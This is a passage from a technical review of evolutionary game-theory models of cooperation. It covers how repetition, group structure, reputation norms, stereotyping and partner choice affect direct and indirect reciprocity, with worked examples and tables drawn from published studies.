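In very long games, defection trails tit-for-tat by b − c, because it gains almost nothing from exploiting a tit-for-tat player once. This deficit cancels defection's advantage over unconditional cooperation when b = 3c. Repetition alone can therefore oppose defection only if b/c is greater than 3, however long the games last. If tit-for-tat were the only alternative to defection, any b greater than c would be enough. The threshold is higher only because defectors can also exploit unconditional cooperators.

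Sets help because agents with the same strategy tend to share one. In the calculation, this multiplies the payoffs between agents with the same strategy by a coefficient σ, which is 1 in a large well-mixed population. Tarnita and colleagues found that even infinitely many sets cannot oppose defection in a one-shot game if b/c is below

1 + (ν + 3)/(ν(ν + 2)).

At ν = 0.5, when one offspring moves every two generations, this threshold is 3.8, which corresponds to a σ of about 1.71. If b = 2 and c = 1, neither mechanism is sufficient alone, but together they succeed:

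| | Defection's lead over unconditional cooperation | Defection's lead over tit-for-tat | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long games, no sets | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| One-shot games, very many sets | 1.29 | 1.29 | 2.57 |
| Very long games, very many sets | 1.29 | −1.71 | −0.43 |

Selection opposes defection only in the last row, where the sum is negative. Defectors still do better than unconditional cooperators there, but by less, and they lose more clearly to tit-for-tat players. By the same calculation, at b/c = 2, pairs must play more than seven rounds on average (δ above about 0.86) for selection to oppose defection. If b/c is below about 1.8, defection wins even with unlimited rounds and unlimited sets.

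Movement between sets has a large effect. At ν = 5, the threshold for one-shot games falls to 1.23, so enough sets can oppose defection at b/c = 2 without any repetition. When there are very many sets, offspring that move usually find an empty one, where cooperators can start again without defectors. Cooperation does best at an intermediate rate of movement. If offspring hardly ever move, almost everyone ends up in the same set, and the population is effectively well mixed. With a limited number of sets, it is also well mixed when offspring move very often, because sharing a set then no longer indicates a common origin.

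### When neighbours are also rivals

In the model of Tarnita and colleagues, agents play within their set but compete with everybody. Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, studied groups whose members play with each other and also mostly imitate each other. An agent therefore has a reason to earn more than its partner, even if both earn little. They call strategies that never earn less than their partner rivals. Permanent defection and tit-for-tat are both rivals.

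They simulated 120 agents playing infinitely long donation games with rare errors. Agents could choose among the 16 deterministic strategies that depend on both players' last moves. New strategies were very rare, as was imitation between groups. Dividing the population into 60 pairs, instead of keeping it together, had a different effect depending on the benefit, with c = 1:

| Benefit b | Effect of dividing the population into pairs |
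|---|---|
| 1.5 | more cooperation |
| 3 | less cooperation |
| 6 | none, full cooperation either way |

At b = 3, nearly everyone in the undivided population used win-stay, lose-shift. Errors protect this strategy against drift towards unconditional cooperation, because a player who uses it and defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator keeps defecting and earns more. In pairs, however, the strategy is vulnerable to a mutant that defects except after mutual defection. Against a win-stay, lose-shift player, the mutant earns about 1.67 per round and its partner earns 0.33. The mutant fails in the undivided population because the residents mostly deal with each other and earn 2. In a pair, the partner can compare itself only with the mutant, and copies it. Pairs of win-stay, lose-shift players earn more than pairs of mutants, which helps their strategy spread between groups, but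 this outweighs the loss within groups only if b is above 5. Once the mutants have taken over, permanent defectors can displace them.

At b = 1.5, the undivided population mostly defects, but dividing it into pairs helps tit-for-tat spread. A tit-for-tat player in a pair always earns the same as its partner in the long run, so it has an even chance of converting a defector. The two tit-for-tat players then earn 0.25 each per round, while two defectors earn nothing, and agents elsewhere imitate the tit-for-tat players. A single tit-for-tat player takes over a divided population of defectors about half the time, compared with 18 per cent of the time for an undivided one.

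When new strategies appeared about as often as agents imitated other groups, cooperation in pairs stayed at around 50 per cent whatever the benefit b. This was again higher than in the undivided population when b was small, and lower when b was large.

Murase and colleagues contrast these results with those of van Veelen and colleagues, in which more assortment always appeared to increase cooperation. In that model, assortment affects whom agents meet. Small groups also affect whom agents compete with, which can cancel the advantage of assortment. Strategies called "friendly rivals" might avoid this problem because they cooperate fully with each other and never earn less than any opponent. The simulations did not include them because they need to remember more than one round.

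Structure and reciprocity can also work against each other when agents change their behaviour readily. In *Directed reciprocity subverts cooperation in highly adaptive populations*, Herings, Peeters and Tenev (2024) placed agents on a circle, where they could be egoistic, altruistic or partly cooperative towards their neighbours. They varied reciprocity, the likelihood that an agent returns value to the neighbour who recently provided it, and inertia, the tendency to repeat earlier choices. With low inertia, reciprocity reduced cooperation. Ohtsuki and Nowak's model has a similar but milder result. When δ is low, agents change strategy after only a few interactions, and reciprocity contributes almost nothing.

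### Does the network only supply repetition?

In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) modelled agents in spatial populations who remembered one round of play. Combining spatial structure with this memory increased cooperation across the whole range of two-player games they examined. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation prevailed even when the temptation to defect was strong, and agents achieved the highest possible joint payoff.

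Results like this don't show which part of the combination is responsible. Dercole and colleagues, in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, credit the repeated dealings rather than the clusters. The example of the agent with 98 interactions supports their view. At b = 3 and c = 1, reducing the number of partners from 49 to four raises δ enough to give a single tit-for-tat player a better-than-random chance of taking over, even without the network's other effects. Ohtsuki and Nowak's figures for δ = 0.9 also suggest that those effects are small once relationships are long.

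But structure can do more than bring the same agents together again. If that were its only effect, it would add nothing in infinitely long games. Tarnita and colleagues found that it does help in such games when b/c is below 3, as did Sun and colleagues in games without errors.

### Large populations without structure

A result from August 2026 suggests that direct reciprocity may not need population structure. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated well-mixed populations of up to 100,000 agents that played infinitely long games and remembered one or two rounds. Populations of 1,000 or more reached almost full cooperation in the donation game, even when helping cost 95 per cent of the benefit it gave. Populations of 10,000 did so at costs of up to 99.7 per cent of the benefit.

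Drift towards unconditional cooperation is still the main danger in these simulations. Nowak explains that cooperation typically ends when reciprocators become too lenient. But in a large population with frequent mutation, many strategies coexist, which slows the drift. With 1,000 agents and strong selection, the population cooperated nearly all the time if between 0.5 and 5 per cent of agents adopted a random strategy in each generation. At mutation rates below 0.01 per cent, it spent more time defecting than cooperating. In a population of 100, however, more frequent mutation shortened periods of cooperation.

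These findings are compatible with the earlier evidence on indirect invasions, which shows how populations lose cooperation but not how often they must. But they show that the oscillations van Veelen and colleagues observed are not inevitable. Tarnita and colleagues' threshold of b/c = 3 does not apply to Nowak's populations, because it was derived for weak selection and these populations cooperated most under intermediate to strong selection.

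However, the process needs a large population, frequent mutation, and new strategies that include many near-certain responses, such as almost always cooperating after mutual cooperation. When Nowak drew every probability evenly between its limits, far fewer games reached the maximum payoff. Errors also have to be rare. In most of the simulations, the error rate for a response could be as low as 1 in 10,000.

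Frequent mutation also weakens the effect of structure. In the model of Tarnita and colleagues, sets lose most of their influence once the number of new strategies per generation exceeds about 1 + ν. Nowak's main simulations had ten new strategies per generation, so under weak selection sets would matter there only if more than about nine offspring moved in each generation. Diversity and structure therefore protect reciprocity under nearly opposite conditions. Fixed neighbours help most in small populations that seldom try new strategies, provided that agents do not mainly compare themselves with the partners they deal with.

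## Does reputation work better on a network?

Unlike direct reciprocity, reputation depends on onlookers, so a network can affect it by shaping who interacts with whom, who observes or gossips with whom, and who imitates whom. In human societies, these networks overlap only partly. People may trade with one set of acquaintances and gossip with another. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* (Takács, Gross and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats ties as the setting for cooperation, a means of monitoring and channels for gossip.

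Reputation can also affect which neighbour an agent copies. In *Inferring Reputation Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation in Spatial Social Dilemma Games* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2012), this strengthens clusters of cooperators. Most models of reputation on networks restrict only one or two of the three roles, which partly explains why their results differ.

### One refusal, several verdicts

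Suppose that Bob, Cleo and Eve are all neighbours of each other. Alice's only neighbour is Bob, and Dan's only neighbour is Cleo. Agents see only what their neighbours do, and everyone starts with a good reputation. Cleo refuses to help Dan, and Bob then refuses to help Cleo because of it. The other four judge Bob as follows:

| | Saw Cleo refuse Dan | Saw Bob refuse Cleo | Opinion of Bob under scoring | Opinion of Bob under simple standing or stern judging |
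|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | no | yes | bad | bad |
| Eve | yes | yes | bad | good |
| Dan | yes | no | still good | still good |
| Cleo | she did it | yes | bad | bad, if she thinks well of herself |

If everyone had seen both refusals, Alice would agree with Eve that Bob's was justified. Instead, she refuses to help him when they next meet. Bob thinks well of himself, so he now considers Alice bad, and the two stop helping each other. In a well-mixed population, opinions diverge only through errors or missed observations. Here they diverge although nobody has made a mistake, because Alice's position in the network kept her from seeing what Cleo did.

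Dan also lacks information, but this does no harm because he never deals with Bob. Agents need to know only how their own neighbours behave to use scoring, but they also need to know about their neighbours' neighbours to use a norm that excuses justified refusals.

### Reputation among fixed neighbours

In *The Evolution of Reputation-Based Cooperation in Regular Networks* (2017), Sasaki, Yamamoto and colleagues restricted whom agents could interact with and imitate, but not whom they could observe. They placed 400 agents on a ring, where each dealt with between 2 and 400 of its nearest neighbours. In every period, each agent could help one random neighbour. At the end of a generation, each agent compared its payoff with that of one random neighbour and might copy that neighbour's strategy. Agents always cooperated, always defected, or discriminated by helping only those they considered good.

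Without discriminators, cooperation almost disappeared, however many neighbours agents had. The rule b/c > k does not apply here because it assumes death-birth updating, in which several neighbours compete for an empty place. When agents compare themselves with just one neighbour, only the border between two clusters matters. With two neighbours each, b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator at the border receives help from its cooperating neighbour half the time and always gives up 1 to help somebody, so it earns 0.5 per period. The defector next to it receives as much help and gives up nothing, so it earns 1.5.

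Discriminators reverse this result. If everyone knows who the defectors are, a discriminator at the border helps only when its randomly chosen recipient is a fellow discriminator. It earns 1 per period, and the defector beside it earns nothing. This holds for any cluster of at least two discriminators. But in a well-mixed population where only one agent in a hundred is a discriminator, they would earn just 0.02 per period from helping each other. They would easily lose more than that by helping a few defectors whose records they don't yet know. Local interaction therefore addresses one of the main weaknesses of reputation, its need for a critical mass of followers.

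How much cooperation follows depends on the norm and on whether agents share their verdicts. Sasaki and colleagues compared a single observer, whose verdict everyone adopts, with a population in which everyone watches and judges separately. Observers misjudged 1 per cent of acts, and agents did the opposite of what they intended 1 per cent of the time. With long generations and a benefit 15 times the cost, the results were:

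| Norm | One shared verdict | Separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple standing | almost full cooperation with nearly any number of neighbours | the same |
| Stern judging | almost full cooperation with nearly any number of neighbours | some with two neighbours, almost none with more |
| Scoring | highest with about 64 neighbours, none in dense networks | highest with fewer neighbours, then declining |
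| Shunning | intermediate | little or none |

When the benefit was lower, sparse networks helped cooperation become established under simple standing and stern judging. When agents judged separately, stern judging could still produce nearly full cooperation in shorter generations, but only if the benefit was high and agents had few neighbours.

The network helps scoring in a different way, by letting its cycle of discriminators, unconditional cooperators and defectors run at different times in different places. In a well-mixed population, this cycle can end in universal defection. On the ring, while defectors take over one cluster of cooperators, discriminators are displacing defectors elsewhere. The unconditional cooperators even raise the cooperation rate, because discriminators who use scoring often refuse to help each other after a justified refusal. But a very dense network has no separate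 regions, and cooperation disappears.

Simple standing with separate verdicts did surprisingly well, given that defectors almost always displaced it in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. The network cannot explain this, since the norm also did well when everyone was everyone's neighbour. More likely reasons are that observers made a fifth as many errors as in those simulations and never missed an interaction.

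On a real network, agents would not see most interactions. In *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, Podder, Righi and Takács (2021) made both information and evolution local and found that the leading eight norms still resisted selfish agents in most scenarios, with a high level of cooperation. So the disagreement between Alice and Eve can threaten cooperation, but it usually doesn't destroy it.

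### When discriminators should keep apart

Clusters help discriminators on the ring because members of a cluster help each other. In *Indirect reciprocity with negative assortment and limited information can promote cooperation*, Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann (2018) found almost the opposite, that reputation in their model can work better when agents meet their own type less often than they would by chance (negative assortment). The model has no explicit network, but one parameter sets how often agents meet their own type and another sets how often discriminators observe each other. Discriminators use scoring, see only part of what happens, forget some of it, and help unknown agents half the time.

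A simplified version shows why mixing matters. Suppose that there is no assortment, that discriminators know the last action of 90 per cent of the others, and that helping gives the recipient b = 3 and lowers the helper's payoff by c = 1. If the next partner is a discriminator, having helped instead of refused raises the expected payoff by 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. Helping is therefore worthwhile if discriminators make up more than 1/2.7 of the population, or 37 per cent. Above that share, unconditional cooperators have the highest payoff and displace discriminators, who sometimes refuse to help, while below it defectors have the highest payoff. Cooperators thus reduce discriminators to the 37 per cent threshold, where they no longer deter defectors.

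If agents of the same type have a weight of 0.93 instead of 1 when partners are drawn, and half the population are discriminators, a discriminator's chance of meeting another falls only from 50 to about 48 per cent. But discriminators also meet slightly more unconditional cooperators, who never refuse them, so they can compete at a higher share of the population. In the simplified version, they settle at about 41 per cent, while 37 per cent is still enough to keep defectors out.

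Brush and colleagues used ten rounds and a benefit ten times the cost. When they applied the weight of 0.93 to both meeting and observing, a mixture of cooperators and discriminators was stable. At 0.98, defectors persisted alongside the other two types. With no assortment, the frequencies of the three types cycled, and a large enough disturbance led to universal defection. Cooperation was also stable when discriminators observed each other more often than chance, because they knew more about each other and directed more of their help to each other.

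Clustering protected cooperators here, as is usually expected, by directing their help to one another. With strong positive assortment, unconditional cooperators could coexist with defectors without any discriminators, so clustering supported cooperation without reputation. Discriminators who often meet each other are penalised for every refusal that is not scored as justified. This also makes the finding hard to apply to networks where neighbours both interact with and observe each other. If the two kinds of assortment are equal, both must be negative for discriminators to stabilise cooperation, but local imitation tends to place similar agents side by side.

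More information did not always help either. Discriminators kept defectors out when they observed 30 per cent of the population each round and remembered 60 per cent of what they knew from one round to the next. With perfect memory, defectors could invade, because unconditional cooperators became more successful and left fewer discriminators to punish defectors. Defectors disappeared again once discriminators observed a large enough part of the population. Some forgetting may be harmless, but *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) reports that fading reputations create severe barriers to cooperation because free riders become harder to identify.

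The stability that Brush and colleagues found is also fragile. In one case, a total information cost of 0.065 was enough for defection to take over, even though full cooperation would have earned each agent 90 over the ten rounds. An advantage this small could easily disappear in a finite population, where chance also affects which strategies spread.

### Judging people by their group

*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) restricts only the flow of information. The population is split into two equal groups, but everyone interacts with everyone and can imitate anyone. Reputations may be public, shared within each group or private.

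Sharing within groups produces favouritism even though no agent's strategy mentions groups. Under stern judging, with errors in 2 per cent of verdicts and of attempts to help, the model's equations give these cooperation rates:

| Who shares reputations | Within groups | Between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 94% | 94% |
| Each group separately | 95% | 49% |
| Nobody | 49% | 49% |

Members of a group act on opinions that the whole group shares, so their own group usually approves of what they do. The other group judges the same acts by its own opinions. Errors gradually reduce agreement between the two groups to the level of chance, and each group ends up considering about half of the other's members bad. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) likewise found that sharing reputations within groups leads agents to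 favour their own group.

Agents can also save effort by judging a whole group at once. In the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues, an observer forms a stereotype by watching one random member of a group and applying that judgment to every member. Stereotypes are inaccurate, but among discriminators their accuracy matters less than how widely they are shared. If stereotypes are public and individual reputations are private, a population cooperates most when everyone relies on stereotypes, because agents then agree with each other.

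This cooperation has no defence against defectors, because an agent in a large group gains almost nothing by helping if others judge it by somebody else's behaviour. By the textbook condition for indirect reciprocity, cooperation is stable only if partners look at individual reputations in more than c/b of decisions. With b = 3 and c = 1, they must therefore use stereotypes in less than two thirds of decisions. In the simulations, likewise, universal defection was the only stable outcome when discriminators used stereotypes in 67 per cent of decisions.

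Agents may pass that limit if individual reputations are costly to look up. Discriminators who stereotype avoid this cost and displace those who don't, but defectors then displace the stereotypers. Kawakatsu and colleagues compare stereotyping to a Trojan horse, because the discriminators it displaces could have kept the defectors out. Stereotyping can also persist after the cost that led to it has fallen. In one case, agents who began by stereotyping continued to do so in about 85 per cent of decisions until the cost of looking up an individual fell below 0.35, when they abruptly stopped.

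Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, reached a more favourable result with a different kind of stereotype. Here an agent sometimes ignores a recipient's own reputation and goes by the overall share of good reputations among those who use the population's established strategy. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and error rates of 2 per cent, the number of stable cooperative combinations of a norm and a strategy rose as follows:

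| Share of decisions based on stereotypes | Stable cooperative combinations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 25 |
| 20% | 44 |
| 60% | 57 |
| 100% | 60 |

Eight of the new combinations cooperate almost as much as the leading eight. They use the same norms and differ from the leading eight only in what a bad donor does when it meets a bad recipient. They become stable once stereotypes guide a large enough share of decisions, which ranges from about 1 to 7 per cent depending on the norm.

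However, only the rare mutants in this model use stereotypes, while the established population still judges individuals. Stereotyping therefore stabilises a strategy by making the mutants less discerning. It adds no protection against unconditional defectors, which all of the new combinations could already resist. Their earlier problem was competition from other cooperative strategies. The results of Wei and colleagues therefore do not address the danger that Kawakatsu and colleagues identified.

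*Group reciprocity and the evolution of stereotyping* assumes that agents use direct experience within their social circle and stereotypes outside it. This limits the damage, because agents remain accountable to the people they know.

### Choosing partners by reputation

So far, an agent could respond to a bad reputation only by refusing to help. If it can choose its partners, it can avoid defectors altogether, and the dilemma of justified refusals largely disappears. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated 10,000 agents in groups of 100, with a benefit only twice the cost. Donors either received a random recipient or could keep looking for one with a good reputation. The average cooperation rates were:

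| | Random recipient | Chosen recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 52% | 96% |
| Standing | 85% | 96% |

When agents could choose their partners, scoring did as well as standing, so agents no longer needed to know why somebody had refused to help. Cooperation remained at 95 per cent in groups of ten but fell to 71 per cent in groups of four, where there were few alternative partners. When the tendency to choose could also evolve, about half of the agents chose their partners and cooperation averaged 88 per cent. Direct reciprocity played no part, since the result barely changed when Roberts cut the number of meetings by a factor of 50.

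Choice has more lasting effects when agents can cut ties and form new ones. Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016), in *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, placed 400 agents on a square grid. Each started with 12 partners, and its ties to the nearest four were permanent. From time to time, an agent dropped the partner with the worst reputation, based on how often each had cooperated, and tried to find the most reputable new partner within its range. Agents cooperated or defected unconditionally, so reputation affected only who was connected to whom.

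When agents could look for partners anywhere, cooperators attracted partners from the whole population and became hubs, and cooperation prevailed. When agents could look only nearby, cooperation rose at first but failed in the long run. Searching nearby limited each agent to at most 24 partners, which kept cooperators from becoming large hubs and left them more vulnerable to defectors.

Khoo and colleagues also varied the probability that an agent could find the most reputable candidate rather than picking one at random. Cooperation generally rose with this probability, but cooperators who searched globally were most common when it was 15 per cent. At higher probabilities, searching nearby was good enough and avoided the extra cost of distant partners.

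By contrast, agents in *Reputation-Based Partner Choice Promotes Cooperation in Social Networks* (Fu, Hauert and colleagues, 2008) did better when they replaced a disreputable partner with a reputable partner of a partner than with a random stranger. The two findings are compatible because a partner's partner is close in the network but can be anywhere in space, so this kind of local search does not limit how many partners a cooperator can attract. Fu and colleagues also found that agents need to switch partners more often when the network is denser or the temptation to defect is greater.

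### How far information needs to travel

A good reputation is useful only among an agent's future partners, so if these are a few fixed neighbours, local information can be enough. A norm that excuses justified refusals also requires neighbours to agree about the recipient's reputation. They are more likely to agree if they know the recipient too, as Eve does, which is one reason closed triads matter.

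When reputations circulate only locally, opinions fragment if agents deal with people outside their own circle. In the two groups studied by Kawakatsu and colleagues, for example, each group has reliable opinions about its own members, but half of all meetings are with the other group. Making each group more consistent internally does not solve this problem, because the disagreement is between the groups. Either reputations have to spread between groups, or agents have to deal mostly with members of their own group.

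Partner choice means that information must travel further, because an agent who looks for distant partners needs to know their reputations. Gossip can supply this information. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) vary the reach of gossip among learning agents, from private opinions to population-wide broadcasts, and find that reach affects how much the agents cooperate. For agents with fixed neighbours, wider gossip is most valuable when it tells them why a neighbour refused someone they have never met.

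## What happens when all three operate at once?

Few models combine direct, indirect and network reciprocity, and two of them differ in whether each agent uses both memory and reputation. In a model published in June 2026, every agent relies on memory with a few neighbours and on reputation with strangers. In the simulations of Righi and Takács, some agents rely on memory and others on reputation, and they compete on a network.

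### Memory for neighbours, reputation for strangers

*A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues, 2026) divides a large population into small neighbourhoods. In each round, a random agent meets either a neighbour or an outsider, and each decides whether to help the other. A share L of these games are local, or between neighbours. Play continues indefinitely, so each agent's payoff is a long-run average, which is L times its average from local games plus (1 − L) times its average from games with outsiders.

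Under the scoring norm, each agent has a public reputation that depends on its last action towards anyone. Neighbours also remember what an agent last did within the neighbourhood. An attempt to help fails with probability s, and the public misjudges an action with probability ε. An agent that means to refuse never helps by accident.

The main strategy is the tit-for-tat discriminator. It copies a neighbour's last local action, and it helps a stranger only if the stranger's reputation is good.

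Kawakatsu and colleagues describe the model as combining direct and indirect reciprocity, but it also has a network element, because agents imitate only their neighbours. To test a strategy, they place one mutant, an agent with a different strategy, in a neighbourhood where everyone else uses the established one. The mutant can spread only if it earns more than its neighbours. Without local games, discriminators who use scoring fail this test against unconditional cooperators.

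### What each kind of play contributes

Games with strangers keep defectors out. When a discriminator helps a stranger, it gives up c and raises its chance of a good reputation by 1 − 2ε. That reputation lasts only until it acts again, so it pays off only if the next game is also with a stranger, which happens with probability 1 − L, and if the stranger's help does not fail. Discriminators therefore earn more than a defector if

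(1 − L)(1 − s)(1 − 2ε)b > c.

For b = 3, c = 1 and both error rates at 10 per cent, L must be below 0.54. Local games don't help here. A defector's neighbours soon stop helping, and since nobody helps by accident, cooperation in that neighbourhood never restarts. The defector and its neighbours then earn nothing from each other, so their payoffs differ only because of their interactions with strangers.

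Local games, on the other hand, keep unconditional cooperators out. In a neighbourhood of two, an unconditional cooperator succeeds in helping its neighbour 90 per cent of the time. The neighbour returns this help, but its own attempts sometimes fail too, so it helps only 81 per cent of the time and comes out ahead. Its local help also impresses strangers. If half of all games are local, it has a good reputation 48 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for discriminators elsewhere. The model's equations then give these average payoffs per game:

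| | Local games | Games with strangers | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 1.53 | 1.31 | 1.42 |
| Its neighbour | 1.89 | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| Defector | 0 | 0.27 | 0.135 |
| Its neighbour | 0 | 0.28 | 0.141 |
| Discriminators elsewhere | 0 | 0.28 | 0.141 |

Unconditional cooperators fail to spread if L is above about 0.42, a threshold that comes from solving a cubic equation. So if between 42 and 54 per cent of games are local, tit-for-tat discriminators can resist both unconditional cooperators and defectors. In neighbourhoods of two, Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that there is such a range whenever

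b/c > 1/((1 − 2ε)(1 − s)),

which is about 1.39 at these error rates. Reputation can therefore resist both threats without a norm that excuses justified refusals, if agents spend the right share of their time with a friend whose behaviour they remember.

### Stable but hardly cooperative

The last row of the table shows a serious problem with this result. Discriminators elsewhere earn 0.14 per game, compared with 2 under full cooperation. They help in 7 per cent of games, but would help in 32 per cent if they dealt only with strangers.

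Tit-for-tat causes this. A single failed attempt to help starts a round of retaliation between neighbours, and after enough failures both refuse permanently. Each local refusal also gives the agent a bad reputation with strangers. Since scoring treats all refusals alike, most discriminators end up with bad reputations and refuse each other as well. The remaining cooperation depends on the public's mistakes. An agent can regain a good reputation by helping a stranger who has one, but if the public never mistook a refusal for help, good reputations would eventually disappear. With half of all games local and both error rates at 1.25 per cent instead of 10, cooperation falls to about 1 per cent.

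The unconditional cooperator in the table earns 1.42, ten times as much as discriminators in other neighbourhoods. It fails to spread only because agents compare themselves with their neighbours, and its one neighbour earns 1.52. If agents could imitate anybody, it would spread quickly. Kawakatsu and colleagues acknowledge that the strategy is not an equilibrium, since a discriminator elsewhere could earn more by cooperating unconditionally. Local imitation usually protects cooperators from defectors, but here it stops unconditional cooperation from spreading through a population that mostly defects.

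The range of safe values for L disappears if agents accidentally help when they mean to refuse, at the same rate as their attempts to help fail. It tends to shrink as neighbourhoods grow. With three agents in each neighbourhood and a 10 per cent error rate, the equations give no safe value, because the unconditional cooperator's two neighbours also play with each other. They help each other less often than they help the cooperator, which lowers their reputations.

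### When the two records support each other

Discriminators do much better if they also consider a neighbour's reputation. Kawakatsu and colleagues vary two probabilities: that an agent helps a neighbour who cooperated locally but has a bad reputation, and that it helps one who refused locally but has a good reputation. Setting each probability to zero or one gives the same four rules as for any agent that keeps separate records of experience and reputation. If everybody in neighbourhoods of two follows the same rule, and half of all games are local, the equations give these cooperation rates:

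| Rule for neighbours | Errors of 10% | Errors of 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust experience (tit-for-tat) | 7% | 1% |
| Trust reputation | 32% | 33% |
| Require both | 7% | 1% |
| Accept either | 65% | 95% |

Tit-for-tat again does badly, as does the rule that requires both records to be good, because agents who follow either one never help a neighbour whose last local action was a refusal. Forgiving a neighbour's refusal therefore generally matters more than forgiving a bad reputation. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that forgiving a bad reputation mattered more only when agents were already very forgiving and errors were rare.

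When agents accept either record, local and global cooperation support each other. Suppose that Alice's attempt to help her neighbour Bob fails. Under tit-for-tat, he would now refuse her. But if she has since helped a stranger, her good reputation persuades Bob to help her again. Their restored cooperation then improves both their reputations with strangers. At error rates of 10 per cent, cooperation depends on the mix of games as follows:

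| Share of games with neighbours | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 47% |

Agents who deal with both neighbours and strangers therefore cooperate more than those who deal with only one group. An agent's local record and reputation are most useful when they come from different interactions. If all games are local, Alice's failed attempt usually spoils both, and she cannot restore her reputation elsewhere. If all games are with strangers, nobody has a local record, so a bad reputation is all that counts.

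This rule also does well in the invasion test if errors are rare. At error rates of 1.25 per cent, neither unconditional cooperators nor defectors can invade when between about 54 and 63 per cent of games are local, and the cooperation rate in that range is about 95 per cent. But at error rates of 10 per cent, no mix of games keeps out both. Unconditional cooperators can invade if less than about 42 per cent of games are local, and defectors can invade if more than about 40 per cent are.

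Defectors succeed in this case because they sometimes acquire a good reputation by mistake, and a forgiving neighbour then helps them. In neighbourhoods of three, the neighbours also help each other, which raises their payoffs. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that the strategy of accepting either record then resisted both kinds of mutant, even with a 20 per cent error rate. A third member therefore makes this more forgiving strategy safer, although it can undermine tit-for-tat discriminators. Generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random, is less effective because defectors benefit from it whatever their reputation.

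The outcome again depends on whom agents imitate. When error rates are 10 per cent and half of all games are local, a defector among agents who accept either record earns 0.27 per game. This is more than its only neighbour earns (0.16) but less than discriminators earn elsewhere (1.30). The defector can therefore take over its neighbourhood if agents imitate only their neighbours, but it could not spread if they compared themselves with the whole population. An unconditional cooperator would earn 1.48, enough to spread if agents imitated anyone.

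Kawakatsu and colleagues call their test more stringent than the usual one, which is true when the mutant is a defector, because defectors can reduce their neighbours' payoffs below everyone else's. The test is easier for the established strategy to pass when the mutant is an unconditional cooperator, because unconditional cooperators raise their neighbours' payoffs. It also covers only one mutant at a time and does not track what happens after a successful invasion.

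### Memory against reputation

Righi and Takács let six types of agent compete on one network. Two of them cooperate or defect unconditionally, and a third plays tit-for-tat. The others decide how to treat a partner by looking at what that partner did to somebody else:

| Type | How Alice decides what to do with Bob |
|---|---|
| Connected reciprocator | She picks someone who is a neighbour of both and copies what Bob last did to them |
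| Unconnected reciprocator | She picks any neighbour of Bob's and copies what he last did to them |
| Stern judge | She also asks whether that third agent cooperated with her, and rewards Bob for refusing one that did not |

Connected reciprocators therefore use only information from closed triads, groups of three agents who are all neighbours of each other. Unconnected reciprocators can use many more sources, including agents Alice will never meet.

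In the main simulations, 240 agents played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Any two agents had a 10 per cent chance of being neighbours, so each had about 24 neighbours, and two neighbours had on average 2.4 others in common. In every period, each agent played once with each neighbour and then had a small chance, usually 5 per cent, of changing strategy. An agent that changed copied either its most successful neighbour or a random neighbour who had done better than itself, depending on the rule in use.

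When tit-for-tat players remembered every partner's last move, they took over in almost every simulation, even if there were few of them at the start. Larger populations did not favour reputation over direct reciprocity. With more than 300 agents, populations that included tit-for-tat players reached full cooperation if agents copied any neighbour who had done better. They did so even though the tit-for-tat players opened with a defection.

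When tit-for-tat players forgot a partner's last move, they returned to their opening move. Even a slight loss of memory ended tit-for-tat's dominance, and connected reciprocators took its place. The populations then either stopped cooperating or cooperated only about half the time, regardless of the update rule or opening move.

A cooperation rate of one half probably results from how connected reciprocators treat each other. They act at random when they have no information, so about half of their first actions are cooperative. After that, each copies something its partner did to somebody else. This copying does little to raise or lower the cooperation rate, even after every defector has gone. Connected reciprocity can therefore outcompete other strategies without producing much cooperation.

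### Why closed triads help

Connected reciprocators also beat unconnected ones in most simulations without tit-for-tat, often even when there were fewer of them at the start. Righi and Takács explain this by the consequences of a refusal. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Cleo are all neighbours. If Bob refuses Cleo, Alice may refuse Bob, which can affect how Cleo treats Alice, so all three feel the consequences within a step or two. If Cleo is not Alice's neighbour, Alice uses Cleo's information but never deals with her, and has less to gain by rewarding Bob for having helped Cleo.

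This explanation is plausible, but the simulations do not test it separately. Since agents copy their neighbours' strategies, Alice and a common neighbour in a closed triad may also be more likely to use the same strategy. Bob's treatment of that neighbour would then be a better guide to how he will treat Alice.

The advantage of closed triads also depends on the network. Righi and Takács tried a regular network made of groups of four, in which everyone had three neighbours inside the group and one outside. Connected reciprocators had a smaller advantage there, and unconnected reciprocators could win if many were present at the start. Most of a partner's neighbours belong to the same group, so connected and unconnected reciprocators often use the same information.

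Unconnected reciprocity can also support cooperation by itself. In one case, a population that began with half unconnected reciprocators, and no tit-for-tat players or connected reciprocators, reached full cooperation. With both types of reciprocator present, cooperation was highest when half of the agents began as connected reciprocators and a quarter as unconnected ones. The type that wins most often therefore does not always produce the most cooperation.

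Stern judges died out in every simulation, even though they had the most detailed information. In this version of the norm, Alice considers Cleo good only if Cleo cooperated with her, so opinions are private and can differ between agents. The random first moves also create many undeserved bad opinions, which lead stern judges to further refusals.

### What depends on how agents imitate

The two update rules produced different levels of cooperation:

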